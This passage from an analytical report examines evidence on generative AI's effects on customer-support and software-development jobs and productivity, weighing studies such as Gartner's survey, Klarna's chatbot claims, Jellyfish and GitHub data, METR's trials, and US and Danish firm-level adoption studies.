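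Other reports from the same months describe a boom in outsourcing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) contrasts the industry's continued growth with a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

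Both counts can be right, because Slok's figures cover only the Philippines and stop in 2025, while Revelio's cover the whole world and run into 2026. If an American bank closes a call centre with 1,000 workers and hires 700 people in Manila, Philippine employment rises by 700 and world employment falls by 300. Slok's total also probably includes IT support and back-office staff, because it comes from the Philippine outsourcing industry's association, which represents those companies too.

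Filipino call-centre workers earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, by Rogelberg's figures, while the American average is about $2,866. A company therefore saves more by automating a job in Ohio than one in Manila, which is consistent with the decline having started in rich countries.

Slok goes further and argues that AI makes support cheaper, so companies buy more of it and employ more people to provide it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use. This could happen, but a series that rises from 2016 is weak evidence for it, because most of the growth came before companies had AI that could talk to customers. Slok also points out that unemployment in the Philippines fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and even a loss of 200,000 call-centre jobs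 would add less than half a percentage point to unemployment in a workforce of around 50 million.

Customer support work is changing even where employment is growing. Whitehead's *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (2026) reports that in South Africa's expanding outsourcing sector, AI handles the routine calls and leaves people with harder problems that take longer. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace tasks in the Philippines and India.

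### What support managers report

Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 275 customer service leaders and found that 21% had cut support workers because of AI (Gibson 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). They cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months.

Headlines tend to quote only one of Gartner's two figures, but they should be read together. If the remaining 79% of organisations made no cuts because of AI, the average organisation lost 3.5% of its support workers to AI in a year and a half. That is not far from Revelio's decline, but this may be a coincidence, since Gartner's average counts a team of 20 as much as one of 20,000 and leaves out reductions made for other reasons.

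Hiring freezes may be reducing headcount more than outright cuts are. In Gartner's survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, while 20% reported forced reductions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave every year. At that rate, a centre that stopped hiring would lose more than half its staff within a year without dismissing anybody. Most of the freezes must therefore be partial or recent, or Gartner's respondents would have reported much bigger reductions. More than half of leaders had also hired specialists to support their AI projects.

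In the Gartner survey, 7% of organisations had rehired staff after earlier cuts, and another 11% planned to within 18 months. Even if all of the 7% had made their cuts because of AI, two-thirds of the organisations that cut staff because of AI had not rehired anyone. Gartner predicts that half of the organisations that made such cuts will rehire by 2027.

Some much larger estimates of rehiring are not credible. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports a survey by SHL, which sells talent assessments, in which 19.1% of American respondents said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. Applied to all American workers, that would be about 30 million people. Yet employers cited AI in only 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Announcements miss many job losses, but not nearly enough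 to explain the difference.

### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the standard example of a firm that replaced its support workers with AI, and of one that regretted it, but neither description is quite accurate.

Klarna stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. By May 2024, a chatbot based on OpenAI's models was handling two-thirds of its customer service requests, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time employees and expected $40 million in extra profit for the year. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that an AI-generated version of Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results, which he said was meant to prove that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

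The 700 figure was an estimate of workload, and Klarna did not dismiss 700 people. It buys most of its support from other companies, which employ a few thousand people to provide it. Klarna's own staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, according to Finextra, because it did not replace people who left. But that count covers all departments and would not normally include outsourced support workers.

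In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and would hire people so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna planned to keep the chatbot. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* explains that the company was testing remote workers who log in when they choose, much as Uber drivers do, and hoped they would eventually replace its outsourced workers. Many outlets reported the change as the failure of the AI project, but Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines and insisted that Klarna was giving AI more support work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. That November he said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 employees, up from an earlier estimate of 700, and put the savings at $60 million (GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025)). A year later a spokesperson told Hong that the company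 had directly hired only a "small number" of skilled people, and that it needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases.

Klarna therefore kept the chatbot but reversed its view of how far it could do without people. The 853 figure still deserves some suspicion. Siemiatkowski made the early claims while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a firm that looks cheap to run is worth more to investors. It is also hard to convert requests handled into workers saved. Suppose a company gets 100 requests, of which 67 are easy and take a person 3 minutes each, and 33 are hard and take 15 minutes each. A chatbot that takes over the easy ones handles two-thirds of the requests but saves only 29% of the working time. Multiplying its share of requests by the size of the old workforce would give more than twice the actual saving. Klarna has not published enough to show whether it allowed for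 this.

The chief executive of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 support roles. Klarna's experience is a reason to ask whose payroll such jobs were on and how many of the people moved to other work.

### What the 15% predicted about jobs

The 15% productivity gain that *Generative AI at Work* found among customer support agents isn't enough to determine whether employment in that occupation should rise or fall, yet economists have used it in forecasts for whole countries.

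If each of a support centre's 100 workers resolves 15% more issues an hour and the number of issues stays the same, the centre needs 87 workers. If cheaper support leads the company to help more customers, and issues rise by 15%, it still needs 100. If issues rise by 30%, it needs 113. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the productivity gain, but warned from the start that they could not observe wages or hiring, and that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI to replace them.

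The study was a better guide to which workers would gain. Alibaba's experiment found the same pattern with a different model, in a different country and on much shorter chats. If AI brings novices close to the level of experienced workers, companies have less reason to pay for experience. The assistant also improved the written English of workers outside the US. Both effects should make cheap offshore workers a better substitute for expensive domestic ones, which is consistent with employment falling first in rich countries while it grew in the Philippines. No one has tested that link directly, and other results from the study suggest less hiring everywhere. New workers reached full speed sooner and fewer of them quit, so the company would have needed fewer recruits for the same work.

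The 15% speedup was least useful for predicting what happened once AI answered customers itself. An assistant that makes workers 15% faster still leaves a person handling every chat, whereas a chatbot that finishes a chat alone removes all of that chat's labour. The saving from a chatbot therefore depends on the share of chats it can finish, which can rise quickly as models improve. A forecaster who had treated 15% as the upper limit of AI's effect on support work could not have anticipated Lunar's 80%.

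The productivity gain also can't be calculated from the fall in headcount alone. If every support worker in the world had become 15% more productive since the peak, a 5.3% fall in employment would mean that the amount of support people provide had grown by about 9%. If that amount had stayed the same, the fall would mean a productivity gain of less than 6%. Choosing between these two explanations would require data on how many problems customers worldwide bring to call centres and how many of those still reach a person.

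## What has AI done in software development?

Developers took up generative AI early, and software remains its most advanced use. A customer support worker's chat goes straight to the customer, but other people have to review a developer's code, combine it with their own and release it before a customer can use it. This difference matters for forecasting because AI's effect, which economists can measure at each stage, shrinks a great deal between writing the code and finishing the product.

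Most of these studies count commits, pull requests and releases. A commit is a saved batch of changes to the code. A pull request is a larger set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. A release is a numbered version of the software, packaged for people to use.

### How much of a faster task reaches the product

Pass-through is the share of a gain on one task that shows up in a firm's final output or employment. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours to ship, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI doubles coding speed. Coding now takes 20 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the feature takes 80 hours. The team can now ship 125 features in the time it used to take to ship 100. A 100% gain in coding speed has raised output by 25%, so pass-through is 25%.

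The saving is smaller if AI-written code takes longer to check. If review used to take 15 of the other 60 hours and now takes 20, the feature takes 85 hours and the team ships about 18% more. In general, the time a feature takes, as a fraction of what it took before, is

(1 − c) + c/g + r

where c is coding's share of the original time, g is how many times faster coding gets, and r is the extra review time as a share of the original total.

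A 40% share for coding is probably too high. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of development time. If the share is 30%, doubling the speed of coding saves only 15% of development time, even if review takes no longer.

### What changed at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) measures pass-through using records from Jellyfish, a company that provides managers with software to track engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They also show when each firm started using AI agents or simpler AI assistants that suggest code while an engineer works.

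Difference-in-differences, the method behind the 15% estimate for support workers, compares the change over time at adopters with the change at comparable non-adopters. If engineers at firm A submit 30% more pull requests a year after it adopts an agent, and engineers at firm B, which has no agent, submit 10% more over the same year, the method attributes the 20-percentage-point difference to the agent. Firm A need not have started out as productive as firm B, because the method compares only changes. But the estimate is right only if pull requests at firm A would also have risen 10% without the agent, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

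Chen and Stratton used a staggered version of the method, which compares early adopters with later ones that have not yet adopted. They defended parallel trends by pointing out that buying software involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons that have little to do with growth. This argument is more convincing for two firms that adopted six months apart than for a firm that still had no coding agent in 2026.

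| Outcome at adopting firms | After AI assistants | After AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |
| All employees | No significant change | No significant change; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |
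| Engineers | No significant change | No significant change; a fall of more than 13.8% ruled out |

The figures for finished work come from Jira, a program teams use to track tasks. Teams mark a task as resolved once its code is in use. A simple count would be misleading if AI led teams to take on bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

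Agents' effect on finished work is uncertain. The data are consistent with a 10% increase, which would be a substantial gain from a single software purchase but much smaller than the increase in code.

Faster coding alone can't produce that gap. In the worked example, a team that ships 25% more features also writes 25% more code, because each feature needs as much code as before. At these firms, code rose by 30% and finished tasks by at most 12%, so if the 30% is right, they wrote at least 16% more code per finished task. Some of the extra code may be wordiness or rework, and some may be waiting for review or may never ship.

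Code review records support the last two explanations. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of code updates for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become the bottleneck. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a colleague still has to understand it before accepting it.

The employment results are much less precise for engineers than for whole firms. The estimate for engineers is compatible with a company having cut 13 of its 100 engineers. A firm's total can also hold steady while it hires fewer young developers. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also can't detect a fall in demand for engineers that both groups share.

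If review limits output, a firm should move engineers from writing code to checking it, but firms did not do this with the earlier assistants. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, analysed the descriptions of about 17 million tasks from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were ones AI could help with, mostly coding that requires little knowledge of the company. Adopting assistants raised that share by one percentage point, so engineers shifted slightly towards the work that AI had made faster.

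### Smaller gains at each stage

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 individual developers, rather than firms, through three generations of AI tools on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a developer types. Interactive agents edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and submit the code for review as a pull request.

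By 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, so comparing adopters with them would understate AI's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
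|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Code counts, such as those Anthropic publishes for its own engineers, correspond to the top of this table, but forecasters should use the bottom to estimate how much more software will reach users.

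No developer in the study experienced the often-quoted sums, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they code. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. This matters here because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active.

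Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a program for packaging software, came with a lasting 23% rise, some of which Docker may have caused. Even if it caused none of the rise, a bias of that size is far too small to explain the 109% rise for interactive agents.

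The 20% increase in releases for interactive agents is larger than any increase in finished work at firms that would be consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, but the studies measured somewhat different things. Demirer and colleagues observed people who had chosen to use the tools, on public projects that are often small. Chen and Stratton counted a whole firm as an adopter from the day it started using the tool, including engineers who ignored it. Releases also varied by product, with Claude Code users releasing 29% more and users of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent showing no clear change.

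Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage below with people's work. If the amount of material grows by a factor A while people's work stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output responds to extra material, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra material makes up for a lack of human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, so extra material makes up for very little. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by 26%, so a better code-writing tool adds almost nothing once code is plentiful.

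The model describes the table well, but it isn't separate evidence for a bottleneck, because Demirer and colleagues chose the 0.25 to fit the shrinking gains. The model also holds people's work at the later stages fixed, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In the 100-hour example, developers spend the time they save on shipping more features, so output can grow more. A firm resembles the model less if it moves people to the stage that limits output.

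Demirer and colleagues counted new applications on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies, where a customer is often waiting for the feature.

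### When a company doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

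AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues' main estimate is that adopting and continuing to use AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5. They can't tell whether the rest came from AI, because it reached all developers at the same time. Their estimates of the initial gain from adoption depend on the method. The basic model gives 42%, while methods that compare each adopter only with colleagues who had not yet adopted give 14% to 18%, which they can't clearly distinguish from zero.

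The effect on review is easier to see. The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company did not close the gap by reviewing faster:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.
- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

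Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

Less human checking has not yet caused obvious damage. The company did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and these problems can take years to appear. The company achieved its doubling partly by relying on AI reviewers before it was clear that they are good enough.

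The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. As a result, its AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Teams that build the tools have run into the same limit. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. She said that verification, review and security now slow her team down, while writing code rarely does.

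At Microsoft, the gain in merged pull requests was smaller and has lasted. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than forecast from the output of colleagues who used neither tool. Many already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those older tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

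The Microsoft study also shows how hard it is to separate a tool's effect from differences among its users. Copilot CLI users gained about twice as much as Claude Code users (25% versus 11%), but in Demirer and colleagues' data, Claude Code users gained by far the most. The two groups of users, or their projects, must differ in ways that neither study fully controlled for.

### The trials, and the developers who would not take part

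All of these studies compare people or firms that adopted AI with others that had not, or had not yet. Randomised trials avoid bias from who chooses to adopt, because chance decides who uses AI, but most trials in software tested older tools.

In the first well-known trial, in 2023, developers wrote a simple web server. According to Imas, those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, then tested an autocomplete tool in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across the three trials combined, which covered 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. The share of automated builds (attempts to assemble the code into a working program) that succeeded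 fell by 5.5 percentage points, an early hint that more code might require more checking.

METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, found that experienced developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and the trial randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

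The result surprised many people, but it probably reflects the kind of project as well as the tools of early 2025. Someone who has worked on a project for years can often make a change faster than they can explain it to an AI. A study of the company that doubled its pull requests found a similar divide. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant.

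METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because AI had become too useful for some developers to take part fairly.

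Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

When developers withhold tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 20 of the 100 hours, but the trial will find no saving if the developer withholds those four tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the tasks that developers did submit. The saving was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten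 substantially, so they could partly predict where AI would help. The tasks they expected AI to shorten most were also the most likely to be missing from the trial.

The people who rely on AI most are the least willing to give it up for a trial, so trials increasingly measure its effect on everyone else. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay.

Surveys can include heavy users, but they again rely on self-assessment, which can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The first estimate falls in the period when the trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

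### What other industries may repeat

Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied adopted AI quickly, with the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rising from almost none to about 90% in little more than a year. Other occupations are already adopting it quickly too. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found that it grew fastest outside software development.

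Speeding up one step can create a bottleneck if the work then needs other people's time. When AI completes a support chat alone, the company gets the whole saving. Most office work is more like code, which other people have to check before it is finished. A lawyer may draft a contract in half the time, but the client and the other side's lawyers still have to read it. If an analyst writes twice as many reports, managers need twice as much time to read them. In such occupations, gains measured at the first step will overstate the gain in finished work, as they did in software.

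The need to check AI's work may slow other industries for longer than it slows software. Code is easier to verify because a computer can run tests on it, and a team can usually undo a bad change within minutes, while a bad diagnosis or a badly drafted will is much harder to undo. Where the law requires a qualified person to sign off, a firm can't hand the checking to AI as the software company did with much of its review. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, the field where AI has advanced furthest.

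The bottleneck can also shift again. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool that helps at a late stage raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at an early stage, because less of its gain is lost in later stages. Reliable AI reviewers could therefore let much of the gain that is now held up reach final output, and the studies up to spring 2026 would then understate what the same firms eventually get from AI.

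How soon latecomers in other industries benefit depends partly on whether the gains come from practice or from better models. In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose as they accumulated AI use, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after new models came out. This suggests that practice matters more, but by the last model release only 36 developers were working without AI, too few for a reliable comparison. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gains held steady for months and then jumped when Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, saw no such rise. This is better evidence, and it suggests that model quality matters more. If so, a firm that adopts in 2027 would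 get most of the gain in coding speed immediately, without the early adopters' months of practice, but it would still have to find people, or software it trusts, to check the results.

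## Do the firms and occupations that use AI most add or shed jobs?

Call-centre employment has fallen worldwide since the end of 2023, while Chen and Stratton detected no change in headcount at 718 firms after the firms adopted AI agents. Two 2026 studies of adopters across many industries point in opposite directions. In the US, economists at Ramp and Revelio Labs combined the two companies' data and found that the firms spending most on AI per employee went on to grow faster than similar firms that had not yet adopted it (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens 2026, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*). In Denmark, economists at the central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, found that firms that started using AI in 2023 went on to hire fewer people (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler 2026, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*).

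| | Kharazian and colleagues | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | US, January 2021 to February 2026 | Denmark, to late 2025 |
| What counts as adoption | Paying AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row | Reporting AI use for the first time in 2023, in an official survey |
| Comparison group | Firms that adopted later, with similar AI spending per employee | Firms in the same industry that reported no AI use |
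| Own earlier trend removed? | No | Yes |
| Total staff | Top third by spending: +10.2%. Others: no detectable change | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Junior or recent staff | Top third: entry-level staff +12.0% | Staff with under two years' service about 24% below trend |

### The American firms that spent most

Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's spending records to Revelio's headcounts for 21,559 firms, of which 5,633 adopted AI. They ranked the adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months. The top third, 1,664 firms, spent about $34 per employee per month, and the rest spent about $3.

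Firms that never adopted would have been a poor comparison group. In the year before adoption, the typical heavy spender grew 8.9%, while the typical never-adopter grew 1.6%. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared early adopters with later ones, as Chen and Stratton did, but only with those that went on to spend similar amounts per employee. Even light spenders appear to gain 6.5% when compared with never-adopters, but the estimate is −0.6%, indistinguishable from zero, when they are compared with later adopters.

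The 10.2% is an average over the 24 months after adoption, though it is often quoted as growth over two years. The gap between heavy spenders and their comparison group was 2% after three months, 21% after a year and 57% after two years. The average is much lower than the later figures, presumably because most of the data come from the early months. Few firms have been observed for two years, so the 57% is very uncertain.

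Kharazian and colleagues read the rising curve as a sign that firms learn to use AI better, but the sums involved make it hard to believe that AI caused all of the staff growth. A firm with the heavy spenders' average figures has 27 employees and spends about $10,800 a year on AI at its initial rate. Growing its staff by 10.2% adds 2.7 people, who would cost roughly $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. AI would have to bring in enough business to support about $30 of wages for every dollar spent on it. That is possible, since cheap tools can be very useful and the firms' AI spending rose later, but a simpler explanation is that companies about to expand buy software and hire people at the same time.

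Venture capital may lead firms both to adopt AI and to hire. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of adopters and 9.5% of never-adopters, and Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, writes that a company's funders predict its AI adoption better than its sector does. A start-up that raises money in March may subscribe to a coding agent in April and hire five people by autumn. Comparing it with a start-up that adopts a year later doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of funding if the later adopter hasn't raised its money yet.

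The check on earlier trends is also imperfect. Heavy spenders' headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before adoption, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average. The result is clearest in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4%, with no such differences before adoption. The gain was not statistically significant in any other sector, and the estimate for finance was slightly negative.

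Entry-level headcount grew faster than total headcount at the heavy spenders, so the entry-level share of the workforce rose by about 1.1 percentage points. Kharazian suggests that these firms want young people who already know how to use AI. But the average heavy spender had only ten entry-level employees, so a 12% increase is about one person.

The headline that AI "isn't killing jobs" is less well supported when jobs are counted instead of firms. Heavy spenders together employed about 44,000 people when they adopted AI, and light spenders about 768,000. A 10.2% increase at the heavy spenders is about 4,500 jobs. The 0.6% decrease at the light spenders, if it were real and applied equally to firms of all sizes, would be about 4,600 jobs lost, roughly cancelling the gain. The decrease may well not be real, but a loss several times larger can't be ruled out either. The data show fast growth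 at a group of small companies, but give almost no evidence on whether adopters as a whole added jobs.

### The Danish firms that started early

The EU's statistics office dropped its AI questions from the 2022 survey of firms' technology use, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so researchers can identify the Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. Bonin and colleagues linked the survey to a register of every wage payment in the country.

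Bonin and colleagues compared each firm with its own past before comparing it with other firms. Suppose a firm had 40 employees at the end of 2022 and had been adding two a year. On that trend, it would have 46 by the end of 2025. If it actually has 41, it is 11% below trend, even though it has grown. They calculated this shortfall for adopters and for non-users in the same industry, and their result is the difference between the two.

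By late 2025 the difference was 11%, and it came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which were about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend overall, although they also moved away from occupations highly exposed to AI. Small firms hired fewer people, especially young university graduates, but did not lay off more. At adopters, employment fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others, while wages did not change. The fastest-growing small firms grew about as quickly with AI as without it, so the shortfall came from firms with middling or weak growth.

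Bonin and colleagues think a firm's AI use and its staffing likely both follow from an overall strategy, and they explicitly do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. For example, the owner of an accounting firm who decides to stop expanding might buy a chatbot subscription and freeze hiring as parts of the same plan. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes a bolder statement from Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank: "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark."

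The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. An earlier version, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), estimated a shortfall of about 8% over two years, or about 14% after reweighting the non-users to resemble adopters more closely. The September version estimates 6% over the same period. Both versions report that adopters and non-users followed their trends equally well before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because fitting a line to each firm's early employment automatically removes most differences in earlier growth.

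The share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) now puts it at 59%. Bonin and colleagues argue that by 2025 the firms still not using AI were no longer a credible comparison group, since a company that has avoided chatbots for three years probably differs from its rivals in other ways. This makes their study of 2023 adopters hard to repeat for later ones. It also casts some doubt on the 11%, because the June version compared adopters with firms that never adopted, which by late 2025 were the holdouts.

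Employment in Denmark's AI-exposed industries has fallen relative to other industries. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of this decline to AI adoption, because adopters shrank more than other firms in their industry. They attribute the rest to exposed industries having more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI.

AI could still have caused some of the other 3 points of the decline, for example if customers used a chatbot instead of hiring a translation agency that doesn't use AI, or if adopters took business from rivals. But a forecaster who attributes the whole decline to firms adopting AI would overstate that effect about fourfold.

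Total employment in Denmark has shown no clear effect from AI. Krogstrup infers that people the adopters would have hired found jobs elsewhere. The small firms that cut back also employ too few people to noticeably change the national total.

### Why the two studies disagree

The American firms that grew had 27 employees on average and the Danish firms that fell short had fewer than 100, so firm size doesn't explain the disagreement. The difference probably has more to do with what the firms sell. Nearly two-thirds of the American heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services, and many had outside investors who expected them to grow quickly. The Danish survey covers a much wider range of businesses. A software start-up can sell to more customers if AI makes its product cheaper to build, but a small accounting firm with a fixed list of local clients may just need one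 fewer bookkeeper.

The two studies also define adopters very differently. A Danish firm can answer yes in the survey if just one employee uses a chatbot, so its closest American counterparts are the light spenders. The results for these two groups are compatible. If the Danish shortfall grew steadily to 6% over two years, it averaged about 3%. The American estimate for light spenders is also a two-year average, and a 3% shortfall falls within its margin of error, which runs from about −4% to +2%.

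Correcting for earlier growth trends could by itself reverse the sign of AI's estimated effect. Suppose a company grew 10% a year before buying AI and 8% a year afterwards, while a comparison firm grew 4% a year throughout. After buying AI, the company grew 4 percentage points a year faster than the comparison firm, but its lead had been 6 points before, so the corrected estimate is a 2-point slowdown.

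- Without a trend correction, the company gains about 8% on the comparison firm in two years, and AI appears to create jobs.
- With one, the company is almost 4% below its own trend and the comparison firm is on its trend, so AI appears to destroy jobs.

The better answer depends on whether the company would have kept growing at 10%. Fast growth often slows for reasons unrelated to AI, so correcting for the earlier trend can make AI look worse than it is at firms that were growing quickly. Without the correction, AI can look better than it is. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this second problem by using later adopters for comparison, but the three warning signs suggest that some of it remains.

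Differences between the countries seem less important. Denmark, like the US, has low hiring and firing costs, and its workers adopted chatbots about as quickly. But American software companies have a far larger home market, which might make it easier for them to turn faster production into growth.

### No effect among the same country's workers

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also used Danish registers and found no effect on employment. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, drawn from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They compared chatbot users with non-users through December 2024, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

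Chatbot use had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result also holds for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their hiring, including of early-career workers, even when they also provided training and their own chatbot.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who looked only at the raw figures for these leading adopters would have wrongly attributed the gap to chatbots.

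The one change was that by December 2024 chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one. Those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other Danish workers, but too few moved to raise the average.

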